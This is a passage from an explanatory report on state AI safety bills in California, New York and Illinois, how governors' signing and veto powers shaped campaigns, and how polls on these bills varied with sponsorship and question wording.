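# Public support for state AI safety bills and campaigns to influence governors' decisions to sign or veto them

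## What can a governor do with an AI safety bill?

Since 2024 the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that impose safety duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In American states, a bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or, in most circumstances, let it take effect unsigned. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026.

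Each time, the governor alone made the decision, so advocates and companies directed their campaigns at the governor. Supporters of the bills have relied on polls that report large majorities in favour. How useful those polls are to a campaign, and whether any campaign could have changed a governor's decision, depends partly on what the law lets a governor do and when.

### Which bills count

An AI safety bill requires developers of the most capable AI models to prevent or report severe harm. The laws define these companies, known as frontier developers, by computing power, cost or revenue. A version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate published shortly before passage covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus smaller models trained on the output of such a model. In Illinois, the heaviest duties apply to the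 largest models, and the Daily Herald reports the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue.

The harms in question are also much larger than, for example, a hiring tool unfairly rejecting an applicant. "Critical harm" in the RAISE print means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with little human intervention, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

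Colorado's SB 189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data to make or assist a decision about an individual, such as a hiring tool (Colorado Politics, *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado*). People must receive notice when AI plays a part in consequential decisions on matters such as jobs, health care and housing (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). After an adverse outcome, they can ask for a human to review the decision. The law replaces a broader one from 2024 that Polis had signed with open reservations. It applies to employers and landlords who use software as well as the firms that make it, regardless of the computing power behind the software. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs regulating may be thinking of a law like Colorado's, or of rules on deepfakes or chatbots,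 and may have no view about frontier developers.

Two California laws of 2026 are borderline cases because neither requires frontier developers to address the risks of their own models, but they belong with the others because they build the auditing industry that stricter laws would rely on. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 bars anyone from selling a covered AI audit in the state without registering from 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation, but the law firm WilmerHale, in a review of the session carried by Mondaq, counts California as the third state with such a framework, alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

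### The bills and their fates

Secondary accounts of the SB 1047 votes differ, so the figures below follow the state's bill history as LegiPlex reproduces it. LegiScan's *CA SB813* gives two tallies for the Senate's last vote on that bill, 37–0 in the history and 39–0 in the roll call, probably because California lets members add their votes afterwards when the result would not change. The other histories come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* and, for New York, BillTrack50's *NY S06953*. The RAISE vote totals are the least certain figures here because they come from *S6953B / A6453B* on Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site.

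| Bill | Final passage | Governor's decision | Core duty in the bill as passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 29 August 2024; Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Be able to shut a model down fully; follow a written safety protocol; release nothing that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Never became law |
| SB 53 (California) | 13 September 2025; Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents | Law |
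| RAISE Act (New York) | 12 June 2025; Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Signed 19 December 2025 | Publish a safety protocol; report incidents within 72 hours; deploy nothing that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Law, with chapter amendments; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 29 May 2026; Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report critical safety incidents | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
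| SB 813 (California) | 30 August 2026; Assembly 67–6, Senate 37–0 | Signed 9 September 2026 | None on developers; the state oversees independent verification organisations | Law |
| AB 1405 (California) | By 31 August 2026 | Signed by 9 September 2026 | None on developers; AI auditors must register and stay independent | Law; registration duty from 2029 |

SB 1047 was the most demanding bill for developers. The digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also lists annual audits from 2026, checks by data-centre operators on customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model, and a new state board to oversee the definition of such models. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool.

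### California: a fixed text and a deadline

California's legislature passes a large share of its bills in the last days of the session. In even-numbered years the session ends on 31 August, and the governor has until 30 September to act on bills passed before 1 September that are in his possession on or after that date, according to the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber 2024). In odd-numbered years the legislature breaks in mid-September, and the governor has thirty days from the break. For bills that arrive earlier in the year, the state constitution gives him twelve days. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law without his signature.

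The governor has less than thirty days to consider a bill, because clerks must first prepare the official copy and deliver it. The Senate gave SB 1047 its final vote on 29 August 2024. The bill reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later, one day before the deadline. During that time he was also working through nearly 1,000 other bills from the session's final days, according to CalMatters. SB 53 reached him ten days after its final vote, and he signed it six days later.

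SB 813 reached Governor Newsom on the afternoon of 8 September 2026, and he signed it the next day. A governor who signs that quickly has almost certainly made up his mind while the bill was still in the legislature, so a letter-writing campaign that began when the bill reached him would have come too late. But Newsom held SB 947, a union-backed bill on automated firing and discipline at work, until 30 September, the last day allowed. Outsiders cannot easily tell in advance whether he will act quickly or wait until the deadline.

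Once the legislature has adjourned, nobody can change a bill's text, so a governor who objects to only one clause must accept or reject the whole bill. The governor can make demands earlier, while legislators are still amending the bill, or veto it and invite another attempt. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the renegotiation took a year. He convened a group of experts on frontier models, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was intended to put its recommendations into law.

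A governor who vetoes a bill explains why in a letter. The California State Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2024) reprints many of these letters, and cost is a recurring reason. When Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's own purchases of automated decision systems, he cited disruption to existing projects and costs outside the budget. He gave different kinds of reasons for vetoing SB 1047. The letters show what a governor wanted to say in public, which may not be what decided the matter. Governors also use signings to send public messages. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as helping innovation as much as safety, while Pritzker used his signing of SB 315 to accuse Congress and the president of failing to pass a similar law.

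### New York: the governor sets the calendar

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 and finished its session in the early hours of 18 June. Hochul signed the act on 19 December, 190 days after passage, which is a longer wait than California's calendar allows.

The delay is possible because the governor's deadline runs from the day a bill is delivered, and the governor has a large say in when that happens. Formally, the chamber that passed a bill first decides when to send it, and must do so before the end of the calendar year. *Governor Hochul Vetoes Lobbying Reform* (2023), by the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), describes a more informal arrangement. Hundreds of bills arriving at once would overwhelm the governor's staff, so the legislature sends them in batches, each when the governor's office is ready and asks for it. The governor then has ten days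 to sign or veto. NYPIRG calls these business days, but the state constitution excludes only Sundays. If she does nothing while the legislature remains formally in session, the bill becomes law. After a final adjournment she has thirty days, and the bill dies if she doesn't sign it.

NYPIRG, which campaigns for open government and was writing about a veto it opposed, says governors often leave popular bills they dislike until the December holidays, when few people are watching. The decision on the RAISE Act also came late, six days before Christmas, but Hochul signed it.

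The governor and a bill's sponsors also bargain in the months before delivery. The governor cannot rewrite the bill, but she can tell the sponsors what changes would make her sign. If they agree, she signs the original bill, which then receives a chapter number in that year's laws. In the new session, the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change the first. The governor signs before the legislature has voted on the changes, so she has to trust its leaders to deliver them. Because a veto in December would force the sponsors to start again, they accept terms they would have voted down in June. For the RAISE Act, the terms included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Longterm Wiki.

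In New York, the governor can sign a bill and still give its opponents part of what they asked for, so a count of signatures and vetoes leaves out a good deal of what the governor does.

### Illinois: more time, and a public way to ask for changes

The Illinois constitution gives the legislature thirty days after passing a bill to present it to the governor, who then has sixty days to act. If the governor does not return the bill in that time, it becomes law. The governor can also use an amendatory veto to send a bill back to the legislature with specific written recommendations for change, which a majority of the members of each house can accept. The governors of California and New York lack this power, and a New York governor who wants changes negotiates them in private.

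The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026. Its House sponsor filed and then withdrew a motion to reconsider, so the record dates final passage to 29 May. The legislature sent the bill to Governor Pritzker on 26 June, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). He signed it on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*), about seven weeks before his sixty-day deadline.

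### Why a veto is usually the end

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois can override a veto. California and New York require a two-thirds vote in each house, and Illinois requires three-fifths. In California, that means 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members.

SB 1047's 30 votes in the Senate were enough for an override, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short, with no vote recorded for 16 seats. By contrast, SB 53, SB 813, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all passed both houses with more votes than an override would need. Even a large majority doesn't always prevent a veto. Hochul vetoed the lobbying bill that NYPIRG wrote about after it passed New York's Assembly unanimously and its Senate 46–16.

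A governor can veto an AI safety bill with little risk of an override, since legislators who voted for the bill may not vote to override her. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. New York's legislature overrode many of Governor George Pataki's budget vetoes in 2003 and 2006 but has rarely overridden a veto since. Illinois has the most recent dramatic case, in 2017, when the legislature enacted a budget and an income-tax increase over Governor Bruce Rauner's vetoes. But Rauner was a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, whereas every bill in the table went from a Democratic legislature to a Democratic governor. The calendar is another obstacle in California, where the regular session is over by late September in even years. The last entry in SB 1047's history, dated the day of the veto, lists consideration of the veto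 as pending.

### Two ways to press a governor

People can try to influence the governor's decision through inside or outside lobbying. Inside lobbying is direct, private contact with officials, such as when a developer's lobbyist meets the governor's lawyers to ask for lower fines. Outside lobbying uses public pressure, such as when an advocacy group asks its members to call the governor's office and releases a poll to the press.

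Most organised campaigns both lobby officials directly and mobilise supporters. A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's three sponsoring organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of the bill. Such groups can discuss the text with staff of the bill's author and ask supporters to write letters. On the other side, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the bill had won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". That account comes from the winning side, but New York requires advocates who spend $5,000 or more on lobbying to report it, so direct lobbying there can be at least partly traced.

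Mass public appeals suit California's calendar better than New York's. A Californian who writes to the governor in September is asking them to sign or veto a bill, and thousands of people can make that request in the same words. In New York, the open question for half a year may be the size of a fine or the definition of a developer, and the people best placed to argue about that are those already involved in the negotiations.

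## What do polls find about support for these bills?

With one exception, polls on AI safety bills have found more voters in favour than opposed, by ratios from about 2.5:1 to 10:1. Most are sponsored polls, meaning that a group with a stake in the result paid for or ran them. Universities and news organisations have mostly asked about AI regulation in general, not about a bill awaiting a governor's decision.

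### Bills in Massachusetts, New York and Illinois

The newest poll on a state's own safety bill comes from Massachusetts. In July 2026, its Senate was about to debate an economic development bill that included a requirement for major AI developers to create safety frameworks, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026). The MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,264 registered voters whether they supported requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the attorney general, and penalizing those that fail to comply. It found that 75% supported these measures, 13% opposed them, and 12% were unsure or declined to answer.

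Anthropic paid for the poll. It makes the Claude models and is the kind of company such a law would regulate. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, notes that Anthropic has long supported stronger oversight than many of its competitors have. The results came out on 20 July, three days before the scheduled debate.

MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reports that support for the bill's nine safety duties ranged from 77% for fines of up to $1 million per violation to 90% for reporting an urgent danger within 24 hours. (GBH's article puts average support for the nine duties at 56%, which cannot be right if the lowest is 77%.) Support was lower for another part of the bill, a fund for AI companies and research, which 50% backed and 31% opposed. When told that New York and California already require safety plans and incident reports,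 79% of respondents wanted similar requirements in Massachusetts.

Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported that 84% of 1,002 registered voters supported New York's RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. Matthew Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, ran the poll online in May 2025, about three weeks before the legislature passed the bill. His article appeared on the website Empire Report, labeled "sponsored content", and does not name a client or include the question's wording.

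Shelter's figures by race are hard to reconcile with his total of 84%. He reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. White voters are a majority of the state's electorate, so support among voters outside these three groups would have to be very low. The regional figures are more plausible, at 87% in New York City, 82% in the suburbs and 83% upstate. The total may well be sound, but the breakdown by race deserves little weight.

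Governors signed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, but polls on either bill are hard to find. The closest figure for Illinois comes from Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53. He told WIRED that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (reprinted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026). He was arguing against a different bill, and he gave no sample size, date or exact question.

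### What advocates and campaign pollsters have asked since 2025

The most frequent pollster on the subject is the AI Policy Institute, a think tank whose stated mission includes using public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters nationwide in June 2026 through opt-in online panels. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards.

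A few months earlier, the institute had polled likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races and in ten close House districts. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% in each group preferred guardrails to no regulation. The eight states did not include California, New York or Illinois, but one of the districts was in California and another in New York.

Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, Inquire, got similar results in October 2026 when it surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio on ten proposals. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each proposal won at least 73% support in both states. The proposal closest to an AI safety bill, government testing before a system's release, won 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. Others concerned parental controls and chatbots. Republicans preferred safety measures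 to a lighter set of rules by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. Inquire does not name a client in its memo and advises candidates to "champion common-sense safety measures", so the memo is not purely a neutral report of results.

Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI regulation, ran a separate October poll that overlapped with Inquire's. They surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. The main finding, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026), was that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from political committees backed by AI companies. Voters could hold that view without supporting any particular safety bill.

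### Universities and news organisations

Pollsters who are not promoting a bill have also found majority support for regulation, but the questions they report do not name a state AI safety bill. The University of Georgia interviewed 1,000 likely voters by telephone in October 2026 for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Nearly seven in ten wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

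National polls show similar views. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Fox News (2026) found in May that 80% of registered voters would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

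Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security or develop AI as fast as possible. It found that 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. According to Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, the poll was from September 2025 and 80% favored keeping the rules. Gallup cautions that it did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, a limitation that applies to most of these polls.

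The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about more concrete proposals, but they resemble Colorado's law on automated decisions more than SB 1047. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents nationally favoured a government test for new AI programs that make critical decisions, for example on hiring or insurance claims. In Ohio, the program found 76% in favour. The researchers chose most of the policies in this series because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties, so bipartisan agreement was likely from the start.

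At least one independent pollster surveyed New Yorkers about AI in the months after Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The Siena Research Institute (2026) interviewed 810 residents in March, and 70% said they were very or somewhat familiar with AI. That figure doesn't measure their views on how to regulate AI developers.

Voters who want AI regulated do not necessarily want states to do it. The AI Policy Institute asked about this in its June poll. Half of voters would let states regulate until Congress acts, another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI at all. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar them. In Massachusetts, 66% wanted their state to lead and 21% wanted it to wait for the federal government. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws, commissioned a poll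 in May 2025. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

Support for a state role looks weaker in the Fox News poll. In it, 39% of respondents said state governments should have "a great deal" of responsibility, compared with 51% for the federal government and 54% for the technology industry. Respondents could name more than one, so the rest do not necessarily want states to stay out.

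### SB 1047 in 2024

Pollsters have asked about SB 1047 more than any other AI safety bill. Those polls were taken when voters had heard less about AI, and the bill was stricter than any that later became law.

David Binder Research, a California firm that works for campaigns and advocacy groups, conducted the first poll. It interviewed 800 likely voters in May 2024, more than three months before the bill's final passage. Its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 77% supported the bill, including 55% who strongly supported it. The published summary doesn't give a figure for opposition or name a client.

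The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found lower support in July. After a question that set out both sides' arguments, 59% of 1,000 Californians supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure. Among Republicans, 44% supported it and 33% opposed it, whereas 73% had supported the proposal in May. If the bill reached Newsom, 52% of all respondents wanted him to sign it, 14% wanted him to veto it and 34% were unsure. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised these results on behalf of another group that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

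Both organisations drew attention to people who work in technology, presumably because opponents argued that the bill would damage their industry. In the AI Policy Institute's breakdown, 64% of tech workers supported the bill and 17% opposed it, compared with 58% and 20% of everyone else. The institute does not give the number of tech workers in the sample. If they were a tenth of it, the margin of error for that group would be about ten points, so the poll cannot show that they were more likely to support the bill than other Californians, though it suggests that they were not broadly hostile. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, the press release, wrongly described support as "even higher" among independents, whose 51% support was below the overall figure.

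By early August, the AI Policy Institute found 65% support for the bill and 25% opposition. Support had risen six points since July, which is within the two polls' combined margin of error, and opposition had also risen. *Poll*, the institute's release for the August survey, also reports that 70% agreed most with the supporters' arguments, which is a separate measure from support for the bill.

Two more polls that year tested how much the wording of the question had affected the answers. The AI Policy Institute wrote one with an economist who opposed the bill, and its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten respondents were in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) is the exception to the general pattern. It found 28% in favour and 46% against, after a question about heavy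 fines on small startups.

The last poll took place while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, hired YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in support, 12% opposed and 10% unsure. Its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), led with a second question, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. With no "unsure" option, 80% chose signing. The release also cites a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of California's Latino voters supported the bill.

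### The polls side by side

The table lists polls on particular state bills, then polls on general questions, with the newest first in each group. A number on its own is the share in favour. D, I and R stand for Democrats, independents (or unaffiliated voters) and Republicans.

| Poll and dates | Respondents and mode | Who paid for it or ran it | Question | For / against / unsure (%) | In favour by party (%) |
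|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassINC Polling Group, 23 June–1 July 2026 | 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts; phone, text and online | Anthropic | Proposed Massachusetts safety rules | 75 / 13 / 12 | – |
| Beacon Research, reported by Shelter, 15–20 May 2025 | 1,002 registered voters in New York; online | Client not named | RAISE Act | 84 / 8 | D 87, I 71, R 82 |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September 2024 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide; online | Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill | SB 1047 | 78 / 12 / 10 | – |
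| *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* | Likely voters in California | California Chamber of Commerce | SB 1047 | 28 / 46 / 26 | – |
| Joint poll, AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Voters in California | AI Policy Institute, with an opponent of the bill | SB 1047 | Over 60; 2.5 times the opposition | – |
| AI Policy Institute, 4–5 August 2024 | 1,000 voters in California; online | AI Policy Institute | SB 1047 | 65 / 25 | D 72, I 62, R 57 |
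| AI Policy Institute, 9 July 2024 | 1,000 Californians; online | AI Policy Institute | SB 1047 | 59 / 20 / 22 | D 71, I 51, R 44 |
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May 2024 | 800 likely voters in California; phone and online | Client not named | The proposal in SB 1047 | 77 | D 82, I 73, R 73 |
| Latino Community Foundation, cited by Economic Security Project Action, 2024 | Latino voters in California | Latino Community Foundation | SB 1047 | 75 | – |
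| Inquire, reported by Stanciuc, 19–22 October 2026 | 501 likely voters in Iowa, 504 in Ohio | Client not named | Government safety tests before release | Iowa 85, Ohio 87 | – |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia; phone | The newspaper, with the University of Georgia | More federal regulation, not company self-regulation | Nearly 70 | D 82, R 61 |
| AP-NORC, reported by Boston 25 News, October 2026 | US adults | Associated Press and NORC | Important that government keeps AI under human control | About 80 | – |
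| Quinnipiac, reported by WSHU, autumn 2026 | Voters | Quinnipiac University | More likely to back a candidate who wants stricter guardrails | Nearly 75 | – |
| Program for Public Consultation, published July 2026 | National sample, plus 11 states and 28 House districts | University of Maryland | Government test for AI that makes critical decisions | 78 / 22 / 0 nationally | D 82, I 67, R 78 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters nationwide; online | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, not no regulation | 78 / 8 / 14 | D 82, R 77 |
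| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters nationwide; phone and online | Fox News | Public interest ahead of innovation | 80 / 19 | D 83, I 82, R 77 |
| AI Policy Institute, 2–8 February 2026 | 3,969 likely voters in eight states; online | AI Policy Institute | Guardrails, not no regulation | 81 / 6 | – |
| AI Policy Institute, 17–21 January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts; online | AI Policy Institute | Guardrails, not no regulation | 81 / 8 | – |
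| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety rules, not maximum speed | 80 / 9 / 11 | D 88, I 79, R 79 |
| Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Voters | Common Sense Media | Regulation by both states and the federal government | 73 | – |

### Whose voters, and when?

Every poll except the Chamber's found more support than opposition, though the strength of support varied. Republicans and Democrats differ less on these bills than on most kinds of regulation. Among the polls with a party breakdown, only the AI Policy Institute's of July 2024 found Republican support below half, and even there more Republicans supported the bill than opposed it. The gap between the parties ranges from four points to 27, so whether AI safety appears nonpartisan depends heavily on the poll. All three governors are Democrats, and at least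 71% of Democrats were in favour in every poll that published the figure.

Most of the recent polls did not measure opinion among those governors' own voters. California has roughly an eighth of the country's people, so YouGov's national sample probably included fewer than 150 Californians, too few for a reliable state figure. YouGov found 78% support nationally, using almost the same description of the bill as David Binder Research had used in California in May, when it found 77%. Californians therefore seem to have been close to the national average, at least on that wording.

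Support may differ from state to state. In surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 74% of the national sample wanted the government to be able to audit AI that makes critical decisions, compared with 70% in Iowa and 67% in Ohio. Across all the competitive states and districts surveyed, support ranged from 58% to 77%. Some of that spread will be due to chance, especially in the smaller district samples, but a governor would have reason to ask for a poll of the state's own voters.

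The timing of the polls also limits what they show. The California polls on SB 1047 with published dates were taken before the legislature's final vote, and the one poll taken while the governor could sign or veto the bill was national. In New York, Beacon Research finished interviewing seven months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and before she negotiated smaller fines and other changes. None of these polls measured what a governor's own voters thought of a bill's final terms while the governor was deciding.

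## How much do the answers depend on wording, and how firmly do voters hold them?

Two online polls of California voters in early August 2024 gave opposite results on SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute polled voters on 4 and 5 August and found 65% in favour and 25% opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired Bold Decision to poll likely voters from 9 to 12 August, and that poll found 28% in favour and 46% opposed. Support almost certainly did not fall by 37 points in a week, so most of the difference must come from what respondents read before they answered.

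### The Chamber of Commerce poll

The Chamber used a push question, one whose wording steers respondents towards one answer. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full text and the questions that came before it. Respondents first read that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The second figure is hard to believe, since the state had about 18 million jobs in total. Just before the question on SB 1047, respondents were asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important.

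The bill was still changing at the time. The Assembly was considering the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| What respondents read | What the bill provided at the time |
|---|---|
| "a new California state regulatory agency to determine how AI models can be developed" | A new Frontier Model Division would issue guidance and standards and review developers' reports. Developers had to consider its guidance but did not need its permission to release a model. |
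| "small startup companies" | The duties covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. They also covered new versions of those models made with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, with no minimum cost. |
| "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, that is $10 million or $30 million. |
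| "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats" | The fines were for breaking duties in the law itself, such as following a safety protocol, and the attorney general had to sue to collect them. |
| "Some say burdensome regulations" could drive companies and jobs out of California | Opponents did argue this. The question gave no argument from supporters. |

Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, defended the question in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, saying it came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the financial penalties. She had a point about the size of the fines. The magazine replied that the attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, but that limit came from amendments made later in August. The July text allowed fines without proof of harm.

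The phrase "small startup companies" is much harder to defend. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the requirements affected only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. That was slightly too strong, because the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the lower threshold would cost about $30 million, which few small startups could afford. That cost would have fallen as computing became cheaper, but the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added a $10 million minimum.

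The question also left out what the bill was for, and didn't mention safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the magazine that 46% opposition was surprisingly low after such a question. Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's result before the Chamber published the full wording, so readers could not at first judge the question.

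The poll shows how voters might react if they heard only from the bill's opponents. Even then, fewer than half opposed the bill and 26% were neutral. The poll gives little evidence of what voters would think after hearing both sides.

### A question that both sides wrote

In September, Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The institute presented the poll as an answer to criticism of earlier polls that had found broad support. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post sympathetic to the bill, describes the poll as the supporters' reply to the Chamber. Both accounts can be true, since each side had accused the other of slanted questions.

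The poll reached 1,018 likely California voters online on 13 and 14 September, while the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk. It found 62% in favour and 25% opposed. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported the bill.

Respondents read that the bill would require developers of large AI models to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. This was close to the final text, although a signed statement to the attorney general had by then replaced certification under penalty of perjury. They also read that a new state board would "regulate these AI models", which overstated the board's role. It would mainly approve updates to the definition of a covered model. Respondents were told that the attorney general could sue, but not that the main fines now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and not about the $100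 million threshold. These wording choices probably lowered support.

Other choices probably raised support. The question gave the bill's official name, which begins with "Safe and Secure Innovation", and put the supporters' arguments last. It also gave opponents the argument one would expect from Ball, that the bill would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), whereas the Chamber would have chosen an argument about jobs.

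The jobs argument does not seem to be enough by itself to turn voters against the bill. The AI Policy Institute's July question included it, along with red tape and harm to small developers, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The question also included the supporters' case, which the Chamber's question left out. But it was slanted too, because it described opponents as accusing the other side of "fear mongering", which may have made them sound unreasonable.

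Supporters got their highest figures when they chose the description. In its national poll, Economic Security Project Action gave examples of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent, such as an AI system shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, and spoke of "reasonable safeguards". Support was 78%, and opposition was 12%, half the opposition in the joint poll that began as this one ended. The national sample probably doesn't explain the high support, since David Binder Research found almost the same support in California with a similar description. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the California poll.

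The polls that gave arguments from both sides are therefore the best guide. They suggest that about 60% of California voters supported SB 1047 and 20–25% opposed it.

Some of that support was not firmly held. Later in the joint poll, respondents read a fuller version of each side's arguments, and 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. They then read that the supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a large union, while the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. After that, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. The share siding with the supporters was 50% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans, compared with 68% and 53% who had backed the bill in the first question. The larger drop among Democrats may reflect the opposition of Pelosi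 and Breed, who are Democrats, though the questions were not identical.

Wording also affects whether voters appear to want a state law. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI safety was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. Someone who prefers a national law but would accept a state one in the meantime could choose the federal answer in the first poll and the California answer in the second.

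### One sample, several answers

When two polls get different results, the cause may be the wording, who took part, or both. The AI Policy Institute's July 2024 survey avoids that problem because the same 1,000 Californians answered 15 questions about SB 1047. The table gives some of the results.

| Question | For (%) | Against (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill, after a description and both sides' arguments | 59 | 20 | 22 |
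| Require safety measures for advanced AI models | 74 | 5 | 20 |
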